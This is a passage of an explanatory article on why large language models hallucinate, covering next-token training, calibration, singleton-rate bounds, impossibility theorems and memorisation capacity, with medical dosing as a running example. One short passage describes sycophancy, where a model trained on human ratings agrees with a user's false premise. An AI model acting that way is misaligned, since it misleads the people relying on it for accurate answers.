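# Hallucination, memorisation and fragility in large language models, and what they mean for mission-critical use

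## How a language model is made and what the terms mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do tools that summarise patient records, draft court filings and write software. Their answers are right often enough that people rely on them. But a model can state a falsehood in the same confident tone as a fact. It can reproduce one passage of its training text word for word yet fail to retain a fact from another, and it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. These failures are a nuisance in a holiday plan, but where a wrong answer can kill someone or send them to prison, people need to know why it was wrong and whether anyone could have caught it. Both depend on how the models work.

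### Predicting the next token

Before a model can use the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra," software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model that its maker describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rarer name may take several, but this example treats "Canberra" as one for simplicity.

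Given the first five words, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The computation is a very long series of simple arithmetic operations, and the adjustable numbers in it are the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. Whatever the model has retained about Australia is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes, not stored in a table of capitals.

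Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through a huge body of text, and at each position the training program compares its prediction with the token that really comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(\text{actual next token})$$

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits. The loss falls to 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9, and zero at 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 17 bits on every token, which is roughly where an untrained model starts. After each batch of text, the program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on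 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94 million.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that in the training text "Canberra" follows the five words 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. A model that gave them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would have an average loss of 2.0 bits. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would reduce that to 0.88 bits, the lowest possible average. Pretraining text carries no "true/false" labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so a web page that names Sydney as the capital pushes the parameters towards Sydney. Even flawless text does not prevent false statements, as the next section explains.

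This is why pretraining tends to produce calibration, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on eight out of ten such days. But the model in the example matched its probabilities to text that was wrong about Australia three times in ten.

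### From predictor to assistant

A pretrained model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Austria?", because quiz questions come in lists. Post-training is the set of later stages that turn the model into an assistant. DeepSeek's engineers first made separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and other work. They trained each one on good worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The engineers then trained one final model to imitate all the specialists.

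Reinforcement learning from human ratings trains a model to give answers that raters like. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that this also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. For example, asking "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?" makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

The finished model still outputs only probabilities, and a separate step picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes the prose livelier, and a setting called temperature widens or narrows the gaps between them. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, plain sampling picks "Sydney" 30% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which lowers the figure for "Sydney" to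 about 16%. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model predicts the next one from the extended text. Once the text contains "Sydney", a further sentence about Sydney as the seat of government is often more likely than a correction.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The answer "I'm not sure, but it may be Sydney" is no more accurate, but it gives the reader a reason to check.

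"Hallucination" came into the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). It now covers two different faults. The first is contradicting a supplied document. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion against analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model writes in its summary that the company beat expectations. The second is making a false claim about the world when no document has been supplied. For example, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse.

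An answer can be true and still commit the first fault. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the input text dates Google's founding to 2001. The correct year is 1998, but the answer contradicts the text. A summary that silently corrects a mistake in a witness statement falsifies the evidence, though the same kind of correction may look harmless or even helpful in other texts.

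Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should first state three things: the reference world used to judge what is true, the part of it available to the model, and the rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In their test case, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. Whether this reply is a hallucination depends on whether the passage or the real world has priority. The scheme also covers agents, which are models set up to take actions through software tools. An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that offers only "Confirm" and "Cancel" has made a false claim about its surroundings.

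The technical literature calls a hallucination *intrinsic* when it contradicts the supplied text. *Extrinsic* first meant a statement that the supplied text could not confirm, whether true or not, but *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) applies it to statements that conflict with the training data or with reality. Plain descriptions are safer than these terms because *extrinsic* has been used in both senses.

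Researchers dispute the definition of hallucination because they disagree about what an answer has to be true to and whether confidence is part of the fault. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Some prefer "confabulation", the term in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), because a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience and a model has no senses. By contrast, *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) argued that to confabulate is to produce false details with no intent to deceive.

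Researchers also disagree about the meaning of the substitute term, "confabulation". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that stay wrong however the question is reworded, which is close to the opposite. Published hallucination rates are also affected, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) cautions that differences in scores between benchmarks partly reflect different definitions.

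### Memory, doubt and stakes

Memorisation is the information that a model keeps about particular training examples, beyond the general patterns they share. A correct output is weak evidence of it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of 2 to the power of 100, a number of 31 digits that a model might have stored or might have worked out. Their measure goes back to the loss. The negative logarithm of a text's probability is also the number of bits that a compression program needs to write the text down with the model's help, so they can measure memorisation as a saving:

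$$\text{memorised bits} = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat{\theta})$$

Here $x$ is the training example, $\theta$ is a reference model that captures only the general patterns, $\hat{\theta}$ is the model under test, and $H$ is the length of the shortest description of $x$ given those models. A random seven-digit telephone number takes about 23 bits to write down. If a model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the number takes about 1 bit to write down using the model, so the model has memorised the other 22 bits.

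Capacity is the most information, in bits, that a model can store about its training data. A model with a capacity of a billion bits could hold about 43 million such telephone numbers and nothing else. A model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example exactly, like a curve with ten adjustable coefficients that has to pass through only five points. Large language models may not be overparameterised, since even DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about twenty tokens per parameter.

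An abstention is a response that doesn't commit to an answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for context. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different, specific and wrong expansion instead of abstaining.

A model is fragile when a change in the input or conditions that should not matter causes a large change in its answer. In a medical example from the semantic entropy paper, a model is asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

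A use is mission-critical if a failure in it can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or the collapse of an essential service. Summarising patient records for doctors would qualify. NIST's example of a dangerous confabulation is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Using the same software to summarise restaurant reviews would not be mission-critical.

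### Four ways to the same wrong dose

Doctors might prescribe a drug at 50 mg a day for a common condition and 5 mg a day for a rare metabolic disease. Suppose a doctor asks a model for the dose in the rare disease, and the model outputs "50 mg". At least four different failures could have produced this error, and it would look the same in each case.

The model may never have learned the dose of 5 mg, because its training text may not have included it, or may have mentioned it only once, in a case report that had no usable effect on the model. The model still has to assign probability to possible next words, and it assigns it to numbers that look like doses.

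The model may instead have learned the dose and later lost it. At some point in pretraining it would have answered correctly, but the parameters that stored the dose also served other purposes, and training on trillions more tokens kept changing them.

The model may also still have the dose stored but give a more common answer instead. The drug's name occurs next to "50 mg" in thousands of documents, and that association outweighs the mention of the rare disease in the question. People make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite the puzzle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's.

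Finally, the wording may have affected the answer. If the model gives 5 mg a probability of 0.48 and 50 mg a probability of 0.52, then changing "starting dose" to "initial dose", or random sampling alone, can determine which dose the doctor sees.

Asking a question again in different words helps to tell some of these apart. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in up to 30 rewordings that added no hints, with varied instructions and sampling settings. If the model answers any version correctly, it has the information and can retrieve it; otherwise, the information is missing or the model can't retrieve it. The remedies they tested worked far better on errors that rewording could fix than on errors that persisted in every version. These persistent errors probably need outside information or retraining.

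Asking once more in different words would most likely have given the doctor 50 mg again. Among the questions that some rewording could rescue, the typical one was answered correctly in only 17% of rewordings on one model and 13% on another. A single correct answer also counts as a rescue, even if the model got it by luck. A model guessing at random among five plausible doses would have about a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries. When every rewording fails, the test does not show whether the model never learned the dose or learned it and lost it. Later sections cover the four failures separately, starting with facts the model never learned.

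## Why training on correct text still produces false statements

A pretrained model would still state falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues proved this by showing that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that reliably writes true statements must already assign them higher probability than false ones. If nothing in the training text distinguishes true statements from false ones, the model will write some of both.

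### From writing statements to judging them

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, split into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Training text comes from a probability distribution $p$ that never produces an error. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it assigns to $E$.

Now imagine a true-or-false test. Half of its statements come from $p$ and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$, each with equal probability. The model can sit this test without any further training. If it gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, the statement gets the label "valid", and otherwise it gets "invalid". Call the share of wrong labels $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". Then for any model whatever:

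$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. If $T$ is the set of statements above the threshold, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$, the gap between how often the model produces such statements and how often they appear in real text.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. One kind is a false statement labelled "valid", which happens only when the model assigns the statement a probability above the threshold of $1/|E|$. The test picks that statement with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so the statement adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

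True statements labelled "invalid" need one more step. Let $B$ be the set of statements at or below the threshold. Real text falls in $B$ with probability $p(B)$, and since half the test comes from real text, these mistakes add $p(B)/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The model must put at least $p(B) - \delta$ of its probability in $B$. Very little of that probability can be on true statements, because $B$ contains at most $|V|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest is on false statements. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

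For a single unknown birthday, the inequality's lower bound is very close to the model's real error rate. Suppose the training text never gives a certain woman's date of birth, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date gets the label "invalid". This label is wrong only for the true date, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ one half. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

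Some models never state a falsehood, such as one that always outputs "I don't know", and the inequality allows for them through $\delta$. If real text gives a date nine times in ten and says "I don't know" the tenth time, a model that always says "I don't know" has a $\delta$ of 0.9, which cancels the rest of the bound. Pretraining tends to reduce $\delta$. If the model gave statements above the threshold too little probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 would lower the loss, so training would tend to make that change. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so it should be close to zero once training has settled. GPT-4 fits this pattern on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's published curves, reprinted in its 2025 preprint, show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after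 reinforcement learning.

### Birthdays and other facts without a pattern

The inequality is useful only if something is known about $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. For facts that follow no rule, the training data provides an estimate. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has no basis for giving the date unless it appeared in the training data. The remaining unknown is how often people will ask about dates that did not appear there.

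Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of quantity, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. This is because any of the 100 was equally likely to have been caught last. The last one would have been a new species only if no other butterfly in the net matched it, which is true of 20 of the 100.

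The counterpart for a language model is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$: the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that "I don't know" is also valid. Whatever the training method, with at least 99% probability:

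$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

The symbol $|E_c|$ stands for the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct date and an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues prove this in their supplement. Training data carries no information about the answer to a question it never covers, so the proof can treat that answer as chosen at random after training ends. Suppose the trained model labels $k$ of the 365 dates "valid". It then mislabels the true date with probability $1 - k/365$ and a false date with probability $k/365$. These average one half for any $k$, so the model does no better than chance in the true-or-false test on unseen questions. Such questions therefore add half their probability to the test's overall error rate,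 and doubling that gives the full probability of an unseen question, which Turing's method estimates as $\text{sr}$.

The third term allows for bad luck in the sample. Its general form in the supplement is $6\ln(3N/\gamma)/\sqrt{N}$, where $\gamma$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With $\gamma$ at 1%, the constant part is $6\ln 300$, about 34.2, which the published formula rounds up to 35. The supplement also describes a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most $\text{sr} - \text{sr}/(\max_c|E_c|+1) + 13/\sqrt{N}$. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the two formulas give:

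| Training examples | Allowance for bad luck | Lowest possible error rate, before subtracting δ | Error rate that a calibrated model need not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the theorem guarantees no minimum hallucination rate. At a million, the allowance still removes more than half of the 20%. At ten billion, it hardly matters, and most of the reduction from 20% comes from the 2/364 term. The usual summary of the theorem, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, is therefore a fair approximation for well-calibrated models with very large training sets, but it is misleading for a small specialist collection.

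The calibrated model in the supplement remembers every fact it saw even once, and errs only on questions it never saw answered. The number of singletons only indicates how many such questions there are, so the theorem does not imply that models get wrong the facts they saw once. Real models make additional errors because they also lose some facts they did see, for storage reasons that the next section explains. The theorem's error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often they occur in the training text. Staff at a rare-disease clinic ask a very different mix of questions, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the mix differs.

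The singleton idea comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which considers statements such as who ate a tuna sandwich where, last Tuesday, and why. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that strings such suggestions into a report of someone's lunch will almost certainly produce a false one. If half of all such statements appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes. The paper's bound does not cover questions or abstentions, and it is useful only when false statements far outnumber true ones. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones from the singleton rate. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so a 20% singleton rate gives no minimum error rate at all. The newer theorem subtracts half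 a percentage point instead.

### Patterns that the model cannot capture

Models also make mistakes where a simple rule exists, such as counting letters. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The model receives the word as tokens rather than letters, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so to apply the rule it needs to have learned how each token is spelled. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. This was a better remedy than training V3 on more examples of counted words would have been.

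The same inequality covers this cause, because a model that is badly suited to a pattern will also do badly in the true-or-false test. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. A trigram model given "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", or with "his mind" if the sentence begins with "He". But its prediction depends only on the words "out of", which are the same in both sentences, so it will be wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it was trained on.

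The singleton rate is consistent with models' accuracy on capitals, but it doesn't explain why they invent references. Training text mentions nearly every country's capital many times, so the singleton rate is about zero, the theorem sets no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. By the same reasoning, models should do well on books and articles, since even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, a university web page and several indexes. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala concluded that these errors are not statistically inevitable, and suggested limited capacity as one possible cause. Kalai and colleagues blame a poor fit between the model and the task, since a plain database of titles built from the same training text would be more reliable. A lookup can therefore fix false citations, but it can't supply a birthday that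 nobody recorded.

### Testing the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records with six fields: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. A bigram model can easily attach one film's director to another film's title. Each model trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000 of its own, and any generated record that matched no real film counted as a hallucination.

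As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in nearly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem predicts this direction, but the slope is half what its popular summary implies. The smaller slope is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because calibration also got worse as singletons became more common. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly, since the exact coefficients varied with the model and the data. Their result supports the trend, but it should not be used to convert a singleton rate into an error rate.

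They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons, and they also learned faster. In a further experiment, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. The smallest model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The theory predicts that a less calibrated model can hallucinate less, so this result is better evidence for the mechanism than the trend alone.

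Repetition is less convincing as a remedy. On the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8–10%. The 40% fall was also in free writing, where no subject is specified. When Miao and Kearns asked for a particular person's details, the error rate stayed about the same as before the repetition, while a normally trained model kept improving. The repetition had made the model write more about people whose details it predicted with high confidence, which would not help a doctor asking about a particular drug.

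### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala explicitly rejected the idea that their theorem shows hallucination can never be eliminated, though many people have read results like these that way. The theorem applies to calibrated models, and later training can give up calibration. The claim that hallucination can never be eliminated comes from a different kind of mathematics.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as any computer program that always returns an answer, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to every input. They number all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every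 model wrong at least once. If each answer must also differ from the outputs of all earlier models (the answer to question 100, for example, differs from those of the first 100 models), every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More data, a larger model or a better prompt does not change this result. Banerjee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop.

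The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on questions such as drug doses, because its truth function is built to contradict the models and nothing suggests that the facts of medicine or law are. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but this shows only that some conceivable set of questions would defeat any model, and people may never ask those questions. They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch with the truth, and that the theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a database. They conclude that models without external aids or human control must not make safety-critical decisions automatically. They may well be right, but the measured error rates of real models support that conclusion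 much better than the theorem does.

OpenAI replied with a simple counterexample, a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can't hold a general conversation. That limitation would be acceptable for some critical uses. A dosing tool that covers 400 drugs and declines all other questions could be very useful in a hospital. Developers have not pushed general chatbots further in this direction in large part because scoring rewards guessing, which a later section covers.

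Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility proof and show that it is compatible with an error rate as close to zero as anyone likes. Both results can hold because an infinite set can have a tiny total probability. Suppose someone picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million. In the same way, a model could be wrong on infinitely many questions that together almost never come up.

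Their proof requires training questions from the same distribution as users' questions, an acceptable answer to every question, and enough data, which is the hardest condition to meet. The program in the proof learns by rote, storing every short question with its answer and returning a blank for the rest. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the program cannot skip them because the proof assumes nothing about language. Suzuki and colleagues argue persuasively that data and algorithms, rather than the limits of computation, cause real hallucinations, though they do not offer rote learning as a practical method. Their word "negligible" is harder to accept where lives are at stake, because it refers to an average over all questions. A model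 could fail on every question about a patient with a very rare disease and barely change that average.

Another group of results concerns how avoiding mistakes can limit the range of statements a learner produces. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a learner that sees correct examples from an unknown "language", meaning an infinite set of valid statements, and must produce new ones. The learner knows only that the language is on some list of candidates. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already proved that, for any list whose members can be numbered, a learner can reach a point after which it makes no more mistakes. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes their algorithm as repeatedly moving to more restrictive sets, so that it may end up covering only a very narrow part of the language.

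Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most interesting lists, no learner can both avoid all errors and cover every valid statement it has not yet seen, so some such loss is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that the valid statements are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. After seeing 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, a learner can safely go on naming ever larger numbers, since it can hit the forbidden one at most once. But however many more examples it sees without a 4, it cannot tell whether 4 is forbidden or has just not come up yet. A learner that avoided all errors and still covered every valid statement would in effect have identified the list, and work by Gold and Angluin from the 1960s onwards shows that this is impossible for most lists.

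The theorem covers every program that writes one token at a time, so it applies to today's chatbots. It assumes that the learner sees only valid examples. If the learner also sees invalid ones, labelled as such, the impossibility disappears for every list whose members can be numbered. In the example, telling the learner that 4 is wrong is enough. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a reason to expect that feedback in post-training can reduce hallucination without making a model too narrow. The theorem does not show how much feedback that would take.

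Full coverage is a strict requirement, so researchers have since asked how much a learner can cover if it may leave some statements out. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report that an error-free learner can always cover half of the language in the long run. No learner can guarantee more, because the examples may make up the other half, and repeating them doesn't count as coverage. They also show that a learner allowed to make errors, even if their share shrinks to zero, can learn from some uncountably large lists that no error-free learner can handle.

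*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that in the worst case a learner that stays valid must leave gaps in some regions of the language, even when its total coverage is excellent. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that strong impossibility results return when statements count only if they come in time. A learner can then achieve breadth only by accepting a few errors, which it can make rare but not eliminate.

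## How much a model can store, and what it gets wrong when memory is short

A large language model has far too little room to store all its pretraining text, and this shortage can itself lead the model to state falsehoods confidently. A common explanation of hallucination assumes the opposite, that models have so many parameters that they memorise their training text instead of learning general patterns, and then fail on anything new. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists overfitting and memorisation among the causes. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes modern models as "often overparameterized", with almost no error on their training data, although it attributes false statements to incomplete knowledge and unfamiliar inputs.

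### Overparameterised models and double descent

The worry about too many parameters comes from curve fitting. A straight line fitted to five measurements may miss the trend, but a curve that passes through all five often swings wildly between them and predicts a sixth badly. The classical view was that adding parameters to a model first lowers and then raises its test error, the error on examples left out of training.

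Neural networks do not follow this rule. Once a model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example, its test error often falls again. Belkin and colleagues described this pattern, called double descent, in 2019. The usual explanation is that a model just large enough to fit every example has only one way to do so, which is likely to be contorted. A larger model has many ways, and training tends to settle on a smooth one. Test error is therefore highest when a model is just large enough to fit the data, and a much larger model may do very well. Even if language models were overparameterised, that alone would not explain their errors.

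### Measuring capacity with random strings

Whether a language model is overparameterised depends on how much it can store. Morris and colleagues measured this with random strings, because a model can predict much of ordinary text from general patterns without memorising it. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704 bits. The strings contain no patterns to learn, so any fall in the loss must come from memorisation.

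They trained small models of the GPT-2 design, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of memorised bits rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 strings. Across model sizes, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 memorised bits per parameter.

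Capacity evidently depends on the model's design, its training and the material it learns, so the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is not universal. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the random-data method to two-layer models that learned random answers to short questions, and found only 0.785 bits. The true capacity could also be higher than 3.6 bits, because training may miss the best arrangement of the parameters.

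Morris and colleagues also tested their figure indirectly on larger models. If capacity limits how much a model retains about each example, it should also limit how well an outsider can use the model's loss on a text to tell whether that text was in the training set. They fitted a formula to predict how well such tests work, scored from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three sizes of training set, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For a model with 125 million parameters, one of the three predictions was 0.09 too high.

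### More text than room

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has a version with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be:

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8 \text{ billion bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That capacity comes to about 0.002 bits per token across 15 trillion training tokens. If general patterns, such as grammar and common phrases, leave 2 bits of each token unpredictable, storing the whole training set would take 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times the model's capacity.

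Newer models have more capacity per training token, but still too little to store all their pretraining text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with just over twenty training tokens per parameter, can store about 0.17 bits per token. This estimate assumes that a measurement on models with at most 20 million parameters holds for one 80,000 times larger and of a different design. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the conclusion holds, because storing everything would take more than ten times the estimated capacity. Large language models are therefore not overparameterised for their pretraining text. They cannot reach near-zero error on it and can retain only some of it.

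This shortage is partly a good thing. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments on web text with the duplicates removed, the models memorised small training sets completely and could finish any training passage from its first 32 tokens. Performance on new text got worse as the data approached the model's capacity, and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. This is double descent again, with the data growing instead of the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages share. On their largest training sets, models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so general patterns explained nearly all the successes.

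There is some evidence that models have spare parameters. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, from GPT-2-XL and two other models. When the researchers chose the heads by testing the model on Wikipedia text, its predictions on that text stayed as good or improved, while it recited fewer training passages word for word. Removing heads at random made the predictions much worse. A model can evidently do without some heads in ordinary use, although it loses some of its stored text when they are removed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reasonably describes models as "generative compressors" that also reproduce some text verbatim.

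Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller collection, reverses the proportions of data and capacity. If a law firm has 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, they total 5 million tokens, or 10 million unpredictable bits on the same assumption. An 8-billion-parameter model can store almost 3,000 times as much, so it can fit every example exactly, and the classical worry about overfitting applies. *Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that Llama models fine-tuned on small legal collections sometimes invented legal sources or misapplied rules.

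A model with room to memorise does not always memorise first. Song and Ye trained small models on division in clock arithmetic, which follows a rule. Some models learned the rule at once, although they had ample room to memorise the training examples. Larger models memorised the examples first and only later got unseen ones right. The reason seems to be that a model memorises faster when the data fills less of its capacity. According to Song and Ye's fitted formula, memorising random data that fills half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 passes through the data, but data that fills a tenth takes only 37. If results from toy arithmetic carry over to legal text, a large model fine-tuned on a small collection would memorise it quickly.

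### Recall as a membership test

A model that cannot store everything has to make errors. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) proved that, under the usual training penalty, the best use of scarce memory is to keep high confidence in every fact and have the same confidence in some falsehoods. Forgetting some facts and giving them low confidence is a worse strategy. Unlike the singleton bound, which concerned facts missing from the training data, this result applies even when the model has seen every fact.

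The analysis starts from the Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set without storing the items themselves. A web browser might use one to check addresses against a list of dangerous sites. The filter is a row of bits, all 0 at first. For each address on the list, a fixed formula picks several positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To check a new address, the program looks up its positions and treats the address as listed if all the bits there are 1. A listed address always passes, but an unlisted one sometimes does too, because other addresses happen to have set the same bits. A shorter row uses less memory but produces more of these false matches.

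Guo and Li treat a model's recall of facts in the same way. There is a very large collection of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date, and a small random selection of them are facts. After training, the model gives any claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Let $\mu_K(x)$ be the share of facts that get the score $x$, and $\mu_N(x)$ the share of non-facts that get it. When there are many facts but they make up a tiny fraction of the plausible claims, the memory required is:

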